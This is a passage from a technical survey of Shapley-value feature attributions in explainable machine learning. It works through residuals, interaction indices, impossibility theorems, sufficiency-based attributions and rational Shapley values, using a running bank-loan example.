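Kumar and colleagues wanted to attach a warning to attributions that don't fully describe a feature's effect. They treat each coalition of features as a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as there are features. An edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labelled with the change in value when that feature is added. If all of a feature's edges have the same number, the attribution describes its effect fully. Otherwise the attribution is an average of unequal numbers.

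Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game*, had shown how to split a game into one component game per player. For feature *i*, take the list of edge changes, written $\nabla v$, and replace every change due to another feature with zero. This gives $\nabla_i v$. Then find the game $v_i$ whose own edge changes come closest to that list by least squares. Its value with all features present is the Shapley value of *i*, and the part of the list that it fails to match is the Shapley residual:

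$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

With two features, the length of this vector is half the size of the interaction term. It is 0 in the first game above and 5 in the second. For the refused applicant, the length is 1 for each feature, which is small beside the attributions of −24 and +11, so the attributions leave out little about this game.

Residuals also help locate interactions among several features. Kumar and colleagues compare the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ when every feature equals 1 and the features are independent with mean 0. Both models give each feature a Shapley value of 1, yet raising $x_2$ by one unit adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. All residuals are zero in the first model. In the second, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have nonzero residuals that sum to zero, which shows that the two interact only with each other.

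In a test on real data, Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree that used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, light raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. Light's attribution is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which looks negligible, but the large residual shows that light did affect the prediction.

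A nonzero residual reveals an interaction in the model when the reference distribution is marginal, but may only reflect a correlation in the data when it is conditional. For example, in the bank's alternative model, which does not use income, the conditional attribution of −6 for low income is the average of −12 when savings are unknown and 0 when they are known. Income's residual therefore has length 6, even though the model contains no interaction.

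With ten features, each feature's full residual has 5,120 entries, one for every edge. Kumar and colleagues therefore report only the residual's length, scaled by the size of the edge changes. This adds one number per feature, but that number doesn't show which other features are involved. The calculation needs every coalition value, which limits it in practice to 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test residuals on users, and they caution that practitioners may misread them just as they misread Shapley values.

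### Listing the interactions

An explanation can instead list interactions separately. For the refused applicant, the entries would be −23 for income, +12 for savings and −2 for the pair, which still sum to −13. This loses nothing, because the three numbers and the average score of 53 are enough to recover all four coalition values.

A list of the effects of every feature and every group of features soon becomes too long as features are added. With ten features, it has 1,023 entries, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) rejects the complete Shapley interaction index as an explanation for this reason. Researchers usually stop at pairs or triples, and then have to decide how to account for the effects of larger groups.

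Suppose three features raise a score by 12 when all are known and otherwise leave it unchanged. Their Shapley values are 4 each. If the list may include pairs but not triples, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 4 and each single feature 0, because it assigns the effects of all larger groups to the largest groups allowed, as *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The Faithful Shapley index uses the entries that best reproduce the coalition values, which gives each pair 6 and each single feature −2. Both lists sum to 12. A reader who doesn't know which index produced the −2 could easily conclude that each feature lowers the score on its own, which none of them does.

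Muschalik and colleagues measured how well lists of different lengths reproduce the coalition values in several applications. Adding pairs to the single-feature attributions greatly improved the fit, although models with important interactions among larger groups needed longer lists. This is good evidence that pairs recover information that Shapley values lose, but not that people can use the longer list. The researchers warn that information overload may lead users to misinterpret it.

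Interactions also take more computation. An exact answer generally requires the value of every coalition, so Muschalik and colleagues precomputed complete sets only for games of up to 16 players, the largest of which have 65,536 coalitions. Decision trees have a faster exact algorithm. *Faith-Shap* (2022) shows that the computation grows much more slowly if the game is known to contain only small interactions. *CUBE* (2025) describes ProxySHAP, which computes interactions exactly for a set of trees that approximates the model and then corrects for the approximation's errors.

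Interactions between features also make a shorter kind of explanation, the sufficient explanation, harder to find. This is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models that add up separate functions, each using a single feature or a small group of features. Finding the smallest sufficient set is very hard in general when functions use groups, even small ones. But if few features interact, so that they form small separate clusters, the number of rounds of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features.

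### The best order of features

Many users ignore the sizes of the attributions and look only at the ranking. The inclusion AUC scores a ranking by adding the features in that order and summing the coalition values after each step, so a ranking scores well if the value rises early. It suits a user who wants to find the features that push a prediction up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, proved that the Shapley values do not contain enough information to find the ranking with the highest inclusion AUC.

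The two games below have the same Shapley values, 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

| Features known | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 5 | 7 |
| A and C | 4 | 6 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 6 | 6 |

In the first game, the order A, B, C has the highest possible score, 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In the second, it scores 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, but B, A, C scores 4 + 7 + 6 = 17. The second game adds 2 points whenever exactly one of B and C is known. This raises the contribution of B or C by 2 when it comes before the other and lowers it by 2 when it comes after. Shapley values average contributions over all orders, so these changes cancel and both games have the same Shapley values.

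Li and colleagues show that such changes are always possible with three or more features. The possible orders fall into at least two groups, and one can alter any game so that its best orders all lie in any chosen group, without changing its Shapley values. This does not hold for two features, because the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between their values alone. So the two games with values of 5 and 5 differ in their interactions but not in their best order.

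The proof allows alterations of any size, so it does not establish how often trained models have misleading rankings. Li and colleagues blame the linearity axiom, and they used tree models for 12 datasets to test methods that drop it. On ten of the datasets, a nonlinear method had a higher average score than every Shapley variant. The winning method varied between datasets, and on the credit data it won by only 3.38 to 3.37. Most of the nonlinear methods also give up completeness.

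### Averages over many people

Analysts also use Shapley values to describe a model's behaviour over a whole population. They usually average the size of each feature's attribution over many cases, ignoring its sign. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners commonly discard features for which this average is small. For the bank's past applicants, the marginal reference gives these attributions:

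| Past applicant | Number | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income, low savings | 40 | −19 | −14 |
| high income, low savings | 10 | +16 | −19 |
| low income, high savings | 10 | −24 | +11 |
| high income, high savings | 40 | +21 | +16 |
| average size | 100 | 20 | 15 |

The global summary is 20 for income and 15 for savings, so it ranks income first, although savings have the larger attribution for ten of the applicants. It also leaves out whether a high income raises or lowers the score. Rare effects nearly vanish in the average. A feature with an attribution of 50 for one applicant in a hundred and 0 for the rest has the same average size, 0.5, as a feature with an attribution of 0.5 for everyone. Discarding both features would barely affect most applicants but might change the decision for the applicant with the attribution of 50.

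The summary plot in the SHAP software keeps more of this information. Each feature has a row with a dot for each person, placed by the attribution and coloured by the feature's value. In the credit example, the dots for low income would lie at −24 and −19, so a reader could see that the same income has different effects. But the row would not show that the difference is related to savings. Neither plotting nor averaging can recover effects that have already cancelled out within one person's attribution, as they did for the light level in the office.

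### Too many counterfactuals

A counterfactual preserves interactions between features because it shows a complete case. But a model with many numerical features would approve countless cases, and the usual method returns only the one nearest to the original.

Watson objects that a single answer suggests more certainty than the method can justify. A case may be nearest by a tiny margin, while the measurements contain errors, the training data are limited, and the search is approximate. The nearest approved case also tends to lie just past the approval mark, where a small error or a different model could turn it back into a refusal. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many models often predict almost equally well while relying on different features. If the bank replaced its model with an equally accurate one,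 the applicant might make the suggested change and still not get the loan.

Some methods therefore return a varied set of counterfactuals. DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) searches for several at once and favours sets whose members differ from one another but stay close to the original case. The user sees several routes to approval and can reject the impossible ones. But fifty counterfactuals with twenty features each make a table of a thousand entries. Watson asks how anyone should prioritise dozens or hundreds of such cases, and proposes summarising them with Shapley values.

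Any short summary of a set of counterfactuals can hide whether features change alone or together. Suppose that in one set of ten, five counterfactuals raise only income and five raise only savings. In another set of ten, five raise both and five reduce only the size of the loan. A count of the changes gives five for income and five for savings in both sets, but raising income alone is enough to change the decision in half of the first set and in none of the second.

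### Summaries written by language models

Developers have begun to use language models to turn attributions into prose. *NEURON* (2026) tested this for clinical predictions over 30 repeated runs. The features mentioned in the text accounted for 94.2% of the total size of the SHAP attributions, and the set of features hardly changed between runs. Even with coverage this high, a text can get the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

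*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that looks for such mistakes. One language model reads the text and extracts each feature's rank, the sign of its attribution and the feature's actual value. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table, and another language model writes instructions for correcting any mismatch. If the first model misreads the text, the check could miss a real error or report a false one.

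*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) scores the same three properties and raises the possibility that a language model may reverse the sign of an attribution it treats as counterintuitive. The scores cover only features for which the text gives enough information, so omitting an awkward feature does not count as an error. In this study, mentions of protected attributes, such as gender, need a separate check. The predictive model never received those attributes, so any mention comes from the language model.

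A text can pass all these checks and still leave an applicant misinformed. The sentence "Your low income counted against you most, and your high savings helped" has the correct ranks, signs and values for the refused application. But the applicant can't learn from it how much a higher income would have helped, because the attributions don't contain that information.

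## Proofs and counterexamples on what an attribution implies

A user is likely to infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero attribution that the feature does not matter. Both inferences can fail even for a model with a single feature, where completeness alone sets the attribution at $f(x) - \mathrm{E}[f(X)]$.

Suppose the feature *x* averages 0 over the reference distribution. The model *f*(*x*) = −*x* outputs 1 when *x* = −1, which is 1 above its average output, so the attribution is +1 even though raising *x* lowers the output. The model *f*(*x*) = *x* outputs its average, 0, when *x* = 0, so the attribution is 0 even though any change in *x* changes the output by the same amount.

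Both attributions correctly measure how far the output is from its average, but the inferences are about how the output would change if the feature moved from its present value. For a linear model, a user can calculate that change from the attribution, because the attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from average. In the first model, dividing the attribution, +1, by the distance, −1, gives the weight, −1. The division fails only when the feature is exactly average, as in the second model. But the user has to know the average and that the model is linear.

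The refused applicant's attributions happen to have the right signs: a high income would have raised the score, and low savings would have lowered it. The sign is always right for a model with a single two-valued feature, because there is only one other value to compare with. With more features, interactions can break this guarantee. The woman in the admissions example received an attribution of 0 for her gender, even though her gender decided the outcome.

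### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a wide class of models, no way of interpreting attributions is sure to avoid these mistakes.

They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the model *f* behaves when feature *j* moves by up to δ from its value in the case *x*, and considers two possible behaviours, $g_0$ and $g_1$, such as a rise and a fall. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of models that follow $g_0$ in that range while the other features keep their values, and $\mathcal F_1$ the set that follow $g_1$. The user sees only the attributions $\Phi(f,\mu,x)$, where μ is the reference distribution, and applies a rule *h*, of any complexity, that turns them into a probability of rejecting $g_0$ in favour of $g_1$.

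Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in $\mathcal F_0$, that the user correctly keeps $g_0$. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models in $\mathcal F_1$, that the user correctly rejects it:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

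Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects $g_0$ at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which always sum to 1.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP with the marginal reference has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models. The theorem needs two assumptions:

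- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends beyond $[x_j-\delta,\ x_j+\delta]$ on both sides, and the reference distribution gives some probability to values in this wider range that lie outside the narrower one. A single background case there is enough.
- The class $\mathcal F$ of models that the user considers possible is rich. For both $g_0$ and $g_1$, it contains every model that follows that behaviour inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of a common type can represent all such functions if they are large enough and the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

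Under these assumptions, for every complete and linear method and every rule *h*,

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

The proof uses models that depend only on feature *j*, so the feature's attribution is $f(x_j)-\mathrm{E}[f(X_j)]$. The first term is the output for the case itself, which the behaviour of interest fixes. The second is an average that includes values outside the range, where the model can do anything. By changing the model there, Bilodeau and colleagues can give the feature any attribution they choose. They construct one model that follows $g_0$ and another that follows $g_1$, with an attribution of zero for every feature in both. The attributions are identical, so the rule rejects $g_0$ with the same probability, *h*(0), for both models. The specificity is then at most 1 − *h*(0) and the sensitivity at most *h*(0), so their sum is at most 1.

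In a small example of the construction, a bank scores applicants by income alone. One applicant, who earns 30 (in thousands), wants to know how the score changes between 25 and 35. Half of the past applicants earn 30 and half earn 50. The table gives the scores under three possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| Model | Score at 25 | Score at 30 | Score at 35 | Score at 50 | Attribution at 30 |
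|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 | −10 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 35 | 60 | −10 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 45 | 20 | +10 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but earning 5 more helps the applicant in A and hurts in B. Models A and C are identical for incomes between 25 and 35, yet their attributions have opposite signs. The difference comes entirely from the people who earn 50, whom the applicant did not ask about.

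Narrowing the question to incomes between 29 and 31 does not help, because completeness still makes the attribution depend on an average that includes the people who earn 50. The gradient does not depend on those people, and it gives the right answer for small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model's curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. The other is finding spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In both tasks, the user cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven had already shown that attribution methods whose output varies continuously can fail for recourse near a model's decision boundary. The new theorem applies at any distance from the boundary.

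Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study the rules for entering cancer trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an example of a conclusion that the theorem puts in doubt. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or does not. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule may raise the hazard ratio when combined with some rules and lower it when combined with others, and these effects can cancel out in the average.

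### Average cases and trained networks

A theorem about the lowest specificity and sensitivity in a rich class can be proved with only one awkward model on each side, so a defender of SHAP can object that the models people train may not look like B or C. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not rule this out, but offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common.

The first is a calculation for a simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. With *n* = 2, *x* = 1, and a reference distribution in which *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages one half, the slope is 2*a* − 1 and the attribution is *a*/2 − 1. Their signs differ whenever *a* lies between 1/2 and 2, which happens in about 29% of draws. For higher powers, and for references in which $x^n$ averages between one half and 1, the signs differ at least a quarter of the time.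 This is an average over models, so the objection about worst cases does not apply. But the user goes wrong here only by relying on the sign alone. Someone who knew that the model had the form *ax*² − *x* could solve for *a* from the attribution and predict the output everywhere.

The second kind of evidence comes from neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five are tables of data on wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three contain images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points and explained 20 test cases per network.

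To establish the right answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. For recourse, the right answer was the direction with the higher average output. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied unusually much compared with the same test on 100 other cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs. They counted a feature as worth raising if its attribution exceeded the cut-off, and counted the model as sensitive to a feature if the absolute value of the attribution did.

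SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, averages of gradients at nearby points, and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but failed on others. On the images, no method did noticeably better than guessing. Ranges from 1% to 50% gave similar results.

The recourse test is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. It applies one cut-off to everybody, regardless of whether a person's value is above or below average. Even in a linear model with a positive weight, a below-average value has a negative attribution, so a person following the rule would lower the feature. Dividing each attribution by the value's difference from the average would correct this, but the experiment did not include that step. Another of its results fits this explanation: Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline at each feature's average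 than at its minimum. Nobody's value is below the minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the attribution matches the slope in a nearly linear model.

The experiments show that reading the sign directly is unreliable for trained networks, and Bilodeau and colleagues point to published fairness work that uses SHAP this way. The spurious-feature test can also lead to the second false inference, the one about zero, because a feature with a large weight gets a small attribution when its value is near average.

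### What extra knowledge restores

The theorem does not rule out inferences by users who know more about the model. If the bank guarantees that the score never changes direction as income rises, models B and C are impossible, and an attribution of −10 can only mean that higher incomes score better. Knowing that the features do not interact does not help, because the models in the proof have no interactions. Knowing a limit on how fast the output can change is not enough either, because the proof also holds for models with such a limit.

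The user can also change the reference. If all the reference cases lie inside the range that the user asked about, the first assumption fails and the proof no longer applies. Merrick and Taly choose the comparison deliberately, and in the extreme version of their approach the user compares the applicant with one person who differs only in income. The attribution for income is then the difference between the two scores.

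Nobody has yet proved the theorem for the conditional reference. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result, but it would need a different proof.

### Running the model instead

Comparing one case with another doesn't require the Shapley formula. Anyone who can run the credit model can set income to high, leave savings unchanged and read off the score of 90. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs it concerns.

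A question about a whole range of values takes more runs. Suppose that the output is now 0, and a user wants to know whether it reaches ε anywhere as a feature rises by up to δ. Suppose also that the output changes by at most *L* per unit of input. If it does reach ε somewhere, it must be above 0 over a stretch of length at least ε/*L* leading up to that point. A randomly chosen value then falls in this stretch with probability at least ε/(*L*δ). After *n* runs,

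$$\mathrm{Sens}\ge 1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},\qquad \mathrm{Spec}=1.$$

The specificity is 100% because a model that stays at 0 never triggers a false positive. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, eleven runs give a sensitivity above 90%.

The number of runs grows steeply when several features may change together. For ten features and the same three numbers, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough. Their formula counts a stretch of 2ε/*L* for each feature, extending to both sides of the point where the output peaks. If the peak lies at the edge of the range, the formula gives too few runs. In the worst case only half of each stretch falls inside the range, which multiplies the number of runs needed by 2¹⁰, to about 20 million. They also prove that the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of features, however the inputs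 are chosen, unless the user knows more about the model.

SHAP also runs the model many times. Each run shows how the model treats one mixture of values. Some of these mixtures may be the ones the applicant cares about, but the user receives only the averages.

Direct queries also have limits. Applicants usually cannot run the bank's model. Even if they could, a query that changes only the income entered may not match real life, where a higher income may bring higher savings. The user also has to know what to ask. An attribution can suggest a feature to try first, but under the theorem's assumptions the suggestion is not guaranteed to be a good one.

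### Features that cannot change the prediction

Since 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva have published a different kind of counterexample, based on logic. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) summarise this work in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also never appears in a minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction.

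Their smallest example has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case to explain, both features are 1. Because the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is, so the first feature is relevant and the second is irrelevant.

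The Shapley values imply the opposite. The average output is 0.75. It is 1 when only the first feature is known and 1.25 when only the second is known. Revealing the first feature raises the average by 0.25 if done before revealing the second and lowers it by 0.25 if done after, so the first feature's attribution is 0. Revealing the second feature adds 0.5 if done before revealing the first and nothing if done after, so its attribution is 0.25. The second feature has a nonzero attribution because it affects the output when the first is 0, and the calculation gives that possibility a weight of one half while the first feature is unknown. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, use a more general version in which one can choose the outputs so that the irrelevant feature's attribution is any number except 0.

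A critic might blame the small number of possible inputs and outputs. Létoffé and colleagues respond with a regression model in which both features vary evenly between −1/2 and 3/2:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1 & \text{if } x_1\ge \tfrac12\\ x_2-2 & \text{if } x_1<\tfrac12 \text{ and } x_2<\tfrac12\\ x_2+1 & \text{if } x_1<\tfrac12 \text{ and } x_2\ge\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The input is $x_1=x_2=1$, and the output is 1. Exact equality is too strict for a continuous output, so two outputs count as the same prediction if they differ by no more than a small margin, below 1/4. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, the output stays at 1 for every $x_2$, so only $x_1$ is relevant.

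When $x_1$ is in the upper half of its range, the output averages 1. When $x_1$ is in the lower half, the output averages −2 for low values of $x_2$ and 2 for high ones, so it averages 0 across that half. The overall average is therefore 1/2. The expected output is 1 if only $x_1$ is known and 3/2, halfway between 1 and 2, if only $x_2$ is known. The attribution to $x_1$ is the average of +1/2 and −1/2, which is 0, and the attribution to $x_2$ is the average of 1 and 0, which is 1/2. Close to this case, the output moves one for one with $x_1$ and does not respond to $x_2$, so the gradient would have identified the right feature.

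This model's output jumps when $x_1$ crosses 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues also give a continuous model whose output changes at a limited rate, and there too the relevant feature gets an attribution of 0 while the irrelevant one gets a nonzero attribution.

### A value function based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and blame the value function. They replace the average output with

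$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the table with two features, the first now gets 1 and the second gets 0. In general, an irrelevant feature scores 0 because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A relevant feature has a positive score because it does this at least once, when it completes a minimal sufficient set. The new scores also work for categorical predictions, which have no average.

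The applicant's low income guarantees refusal, because a low earner scores 20 or 40. High savings don't, because a high earner with high savings scores 90. Income therefore gets an attribution of 1 and savings get 0. If the bank lowered the approval mark to 35, the applicant would get the loan and the attributions would switch to 0 for income and 1 for savings, because high savings would now guarantee approval. The ordinary attributions do not depend on the mark. If the prediction to explain is the exact score of 40, neither feature is sufficient alone and each gets one half. With the new value function, the user must therefore specify which outcome to explain, and the attributions depend on that choice.

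However, the scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they do not show whether a feature pushes the output up or down, or by how many points. Sufficiency is also all or nothing, so a set of features that secures the prediction in 999 of 1,000 situations counts the same as one that never does.

Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is slow for complex models, so nuSHAP, the software for the new scores, can check a sample of cases instead. A set of features passes if no sampled case has the same values for those features but a different prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not fully reflect the model. If nobody else in the sample has a person's exact income, income passes as sufficient on its own unless the software treats nearby incomes as equal. Sundararajan and Najmi found that unique values cause a similar problem for the conditional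 reference.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets. Their measure of agreement gives most weight to the top three features and is close to 1 when the leading features match. Its average ranged from 0.84, on a four-feature dataset of flowers, to 0, on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but the highest averages do not fit that conclusion. Either way, disagreement between the rankings cannot show which definition of importance is better.

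The counterexamples need the same caution. Létoffé and colleagues define an attribution as misleading if it conflicts with relevance, and by that definition the case against SHAP is conclusive. But the Shapley value measures a different kind of importance. Relevance concerns which features could change this prediction, while the Shapley value, as an average contribution, concerns how the output came to differ from the average. In the two-feature example, someone who learns only that the second feature is 1 should raise their expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the attribution of 0.25 correctly records half of that change.

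Relevance can also leave a user poorly informed. If the first feature is likely to change to 0 next month, the second feature would then determine whether the output becomes −0.5 or 1.5, yet the second feature's corrected score is 0.

This reply justifies the numbers but not the common reading of them. Létoffé and colleagues trace the belief that zero means "no importance" back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Anyone who applies that belief to the example will overlook the only feature that can change the prediction on its own.

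### Which columns count as features

The examples so far take the list of features as given. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows that attributions computed with the conditional reference also depend on how many columns record the same fact.

Suppose the bank's table lists savings twice, once in pounds and once in euros. The second column adds no information, so every coalition that contains either column has the same value as one that contains both. With one savings column, the conditional attributions were −34.5 for income and +21.5 for savings. With two, a savings column comes before income in two thirds of the orders instead of half, so income gets

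$$\tfrac13(24-53)+\tfrac23(40-80)\approx-36.3.$$

Each savings column gets about +11.7, for a total of +23.3. The attributions to both facts have changed, although the model's predictions for real applicants have not.

The same thing can happen in an audit for discrimination. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that always coincide. Two auditors of the same model will get different attributions for the sensitive feature if only one of them counts the harmless-looking column as a separate feature. Asymmetric Shapley values solve this if the auditors know which feature causes the other, because the effect then gets zero and the remaining attributions do not change. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation. The marginal reference avoids the problem for columns that the model ignores, but if the model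 uses both columns, the marginal reference tests it on applicants whose savings in pounds do not match their savings in euros.

Kumar and colleagues reject two justifications for Shapley values: their mathematical properties and their fit with people's reasons for wanting an explanation. Their argument against the second relies on existing literature about what people expect from an explanation, not on new tests with users. That argument would still hold if researchers agreed on a value function and a list of features.

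## Rational Shapley values and their worked demonstrations

Shapley values may fit poorly with people's reasons for wanting an explanation, so *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021, preprint) starts from those reasons. Watson's Oxford thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), gives a fuller account. He treats an explanation as an aid to a decision, such as whether a defendant should sue the makers of a risk score, which diet a patient should follow, or what a loan applicant should change before applying again. The method keeps Shapley's formula but uses the person's aims and beliefs to select the comparison cases.

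### Explanation as an aid to a decision

Watson takes his account of rational choice from decision theory. A person can choose from a set of actions *A* but does not know which of a set of outcomes *H* is the true one. A utility function *u*(*a*, *h*) scores how good it is to take action *a* if the outcome is *h*. A credence function *p*(*h* | *e*) gives the person's degree of belief in *h* after seeing evidence *e*. The expected utility of an action weights its scores by these beliefs:

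$$\mathrm{E}[u(a,H)\mid e]=\sum_{h\in H}p(h\mid e)\,u(a,h).$$

A rational person chooses the action $a^*$ with the highest expected utility. Their beliefs must obey the laws of probability, and their preferences must be consistent, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The method's name uses "rational" only in this sense, and a rational person can still hold false beliefs.

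Suppose the refused applicant with low income and high savings could take a better-paid but less pleasant job and then apply again. The applicant rates taking the job at 4 if a high income would secure the loan and −2 if it would not, and rates staying in the present job at 0 either way. Taking the new job is the better choice if the applicant thinks the probability that a high income would secure the loan is above one third, and an explanation can help by changing that estimate.

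### Which comparison cases are relevant

To define a relevant subspace, Watson divides the model's possible outputs into two sets, $Y_0$, which contains the actual prediction, and $Y_1$, which contains the alternative that the person has in mind. He also divides the features into a set *S*, whose values the person wants to fix or restrict, and the remaining features *R*. A comparison case is relevant if it meets three conditions:

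- The model's output for the case is in $Y_1$.
- The case's values for the features in *S* come from a range or distribution $D_S$ that the person allows. They may have to equal the person's own values or just lie close to them.
- The case's values for the features in *R* come from a reference distribution $D_R$, which can be marginal, conditional or causal.

At the bank, an applicant who asks "Why was I refused when others were approved?" puts scores of 60 or more in $Y_1$ and leaves *S* empty. The relevant cases are then the 40 approved applicants, which gives −50 for income and 0 for savings, as before. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused when other low earners were approved?" puts income in *S*. All past low earners scored 20 or 40, so the relevant subspace is empty, and the applicant learns that the question wrongly assumes some of them were approved.

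Placing a feature in *S* can also keep it out of the explanation, just as income got zero in the comparison with other low earners. An applicant who can't change their age might therefore ask to be compared with people of the same age.

Up to this point, Watson's method resembles that of Merrick and Taly, who also choose a comparison to suit the question. Watson goes further by using the decision to choose between comparisons.

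### The reward and the search

Let $\Phi(Z)$ be the list of attributions computed with comparison cases *Z*. Watson defines the reward as the expected utility of the best action for someone whose evidence is that list:

$$R(Z)=\mathrm{E}[u(a^*,H)\mid\Phi(Z)].$$

His rationality axiom requires that no other set of comparison cases has a higher expected reward.

The algorithm begins with the ordinary Shapley values and their reward. The user then proposes several candidate subspaces. For each one, the algorithm draws comparison cases, computes the attributions and records the reward, or reports a failure if it finds no cases. It returns the attributions with the highest reward. Watson draws all his comparison cases from existing data, which avoids impossible combinations within a case but leaves few cases where the data are sparse.

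The refused applicant might try three groups. The beliefs in this table are invented, because the attributions do not determine them.

| Comparison group | Income | Savings | Belief that a high income would secure the loan | Best action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 past applicants | −24 | +11 | 0.6 | take the job | 1.6 |
| the 40 approved applicants | −50 | 0 | 0.8 | take the job | 2.8 |
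| the 50 low earners | 0 | +16 | 0.3 | stay | 0 |

The algorithm returns −50 and 0. This is a good result for the applicant, since a high income would raise the score to 90.

Watson deliberately gives no rule for choosing the candidates or for turning attributions into beliefs. He wants people to explore different groups and take in new information according to their own goals, which he thinks no general rule could capture. Users who can't state their utilities and beliefs as numbers may rank the lists of attributions instead. This freedom makes the method widely applicable, but two people with the same data and utilities can get different "rational" explanations. The number of possible groups can also grow exponentially with the number of features, so the user's guesses about where to look matter a great deal.

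### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

To support the method, Watson states a theorem that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy both the usual axioms and the rationality axiom, provided the relevant subspace is not empty.

Part of the proof is straightforward. Once someone has fixed the comparison set, Shapley's own theorem already makes the attributions unique.

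The rest of the proof has to show that the relevant subspace has the highest reward. Watson argues by contradiction, supposing that some other set has a higher one. He argues that at least one attribution from the relevant subspace would then have to be too large or too small, which could happen only if $D_S$ or $D_R$ let a feature vary too much or too little. But he says the relevant subspace specifies both correctly by definition.

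The definition doesn't guarantee this, because its three conditions concern only outputs and feature values, not utilities, beliefs or rewards. Suppose the refused applicant asks for a comparison with the 40 approved applicants, which has a reward of 2.8. If a list from some other group raised the applicant's belief to 0.9, its reward would be 3.4. The proof would then imply that the applicant had misdescribed their question. The proof is circular because, in effect, any set with a higher reward counts as evidence of such a mistake.

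Defining the relevant subspace as the set with the highest reward would repair this step, but it would not make the attributions unique. Two comparison groups can produce different lists and still leave the applicant with the same belief and the same best action. For example, comparing the refused applicant with the ten past applicants who had high income and low savings gives −40 and +30 instead of −50 and 0. If both lists led to a belief of 0.8, the axiom would rank them equally.

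### A stand-in for COMPAS

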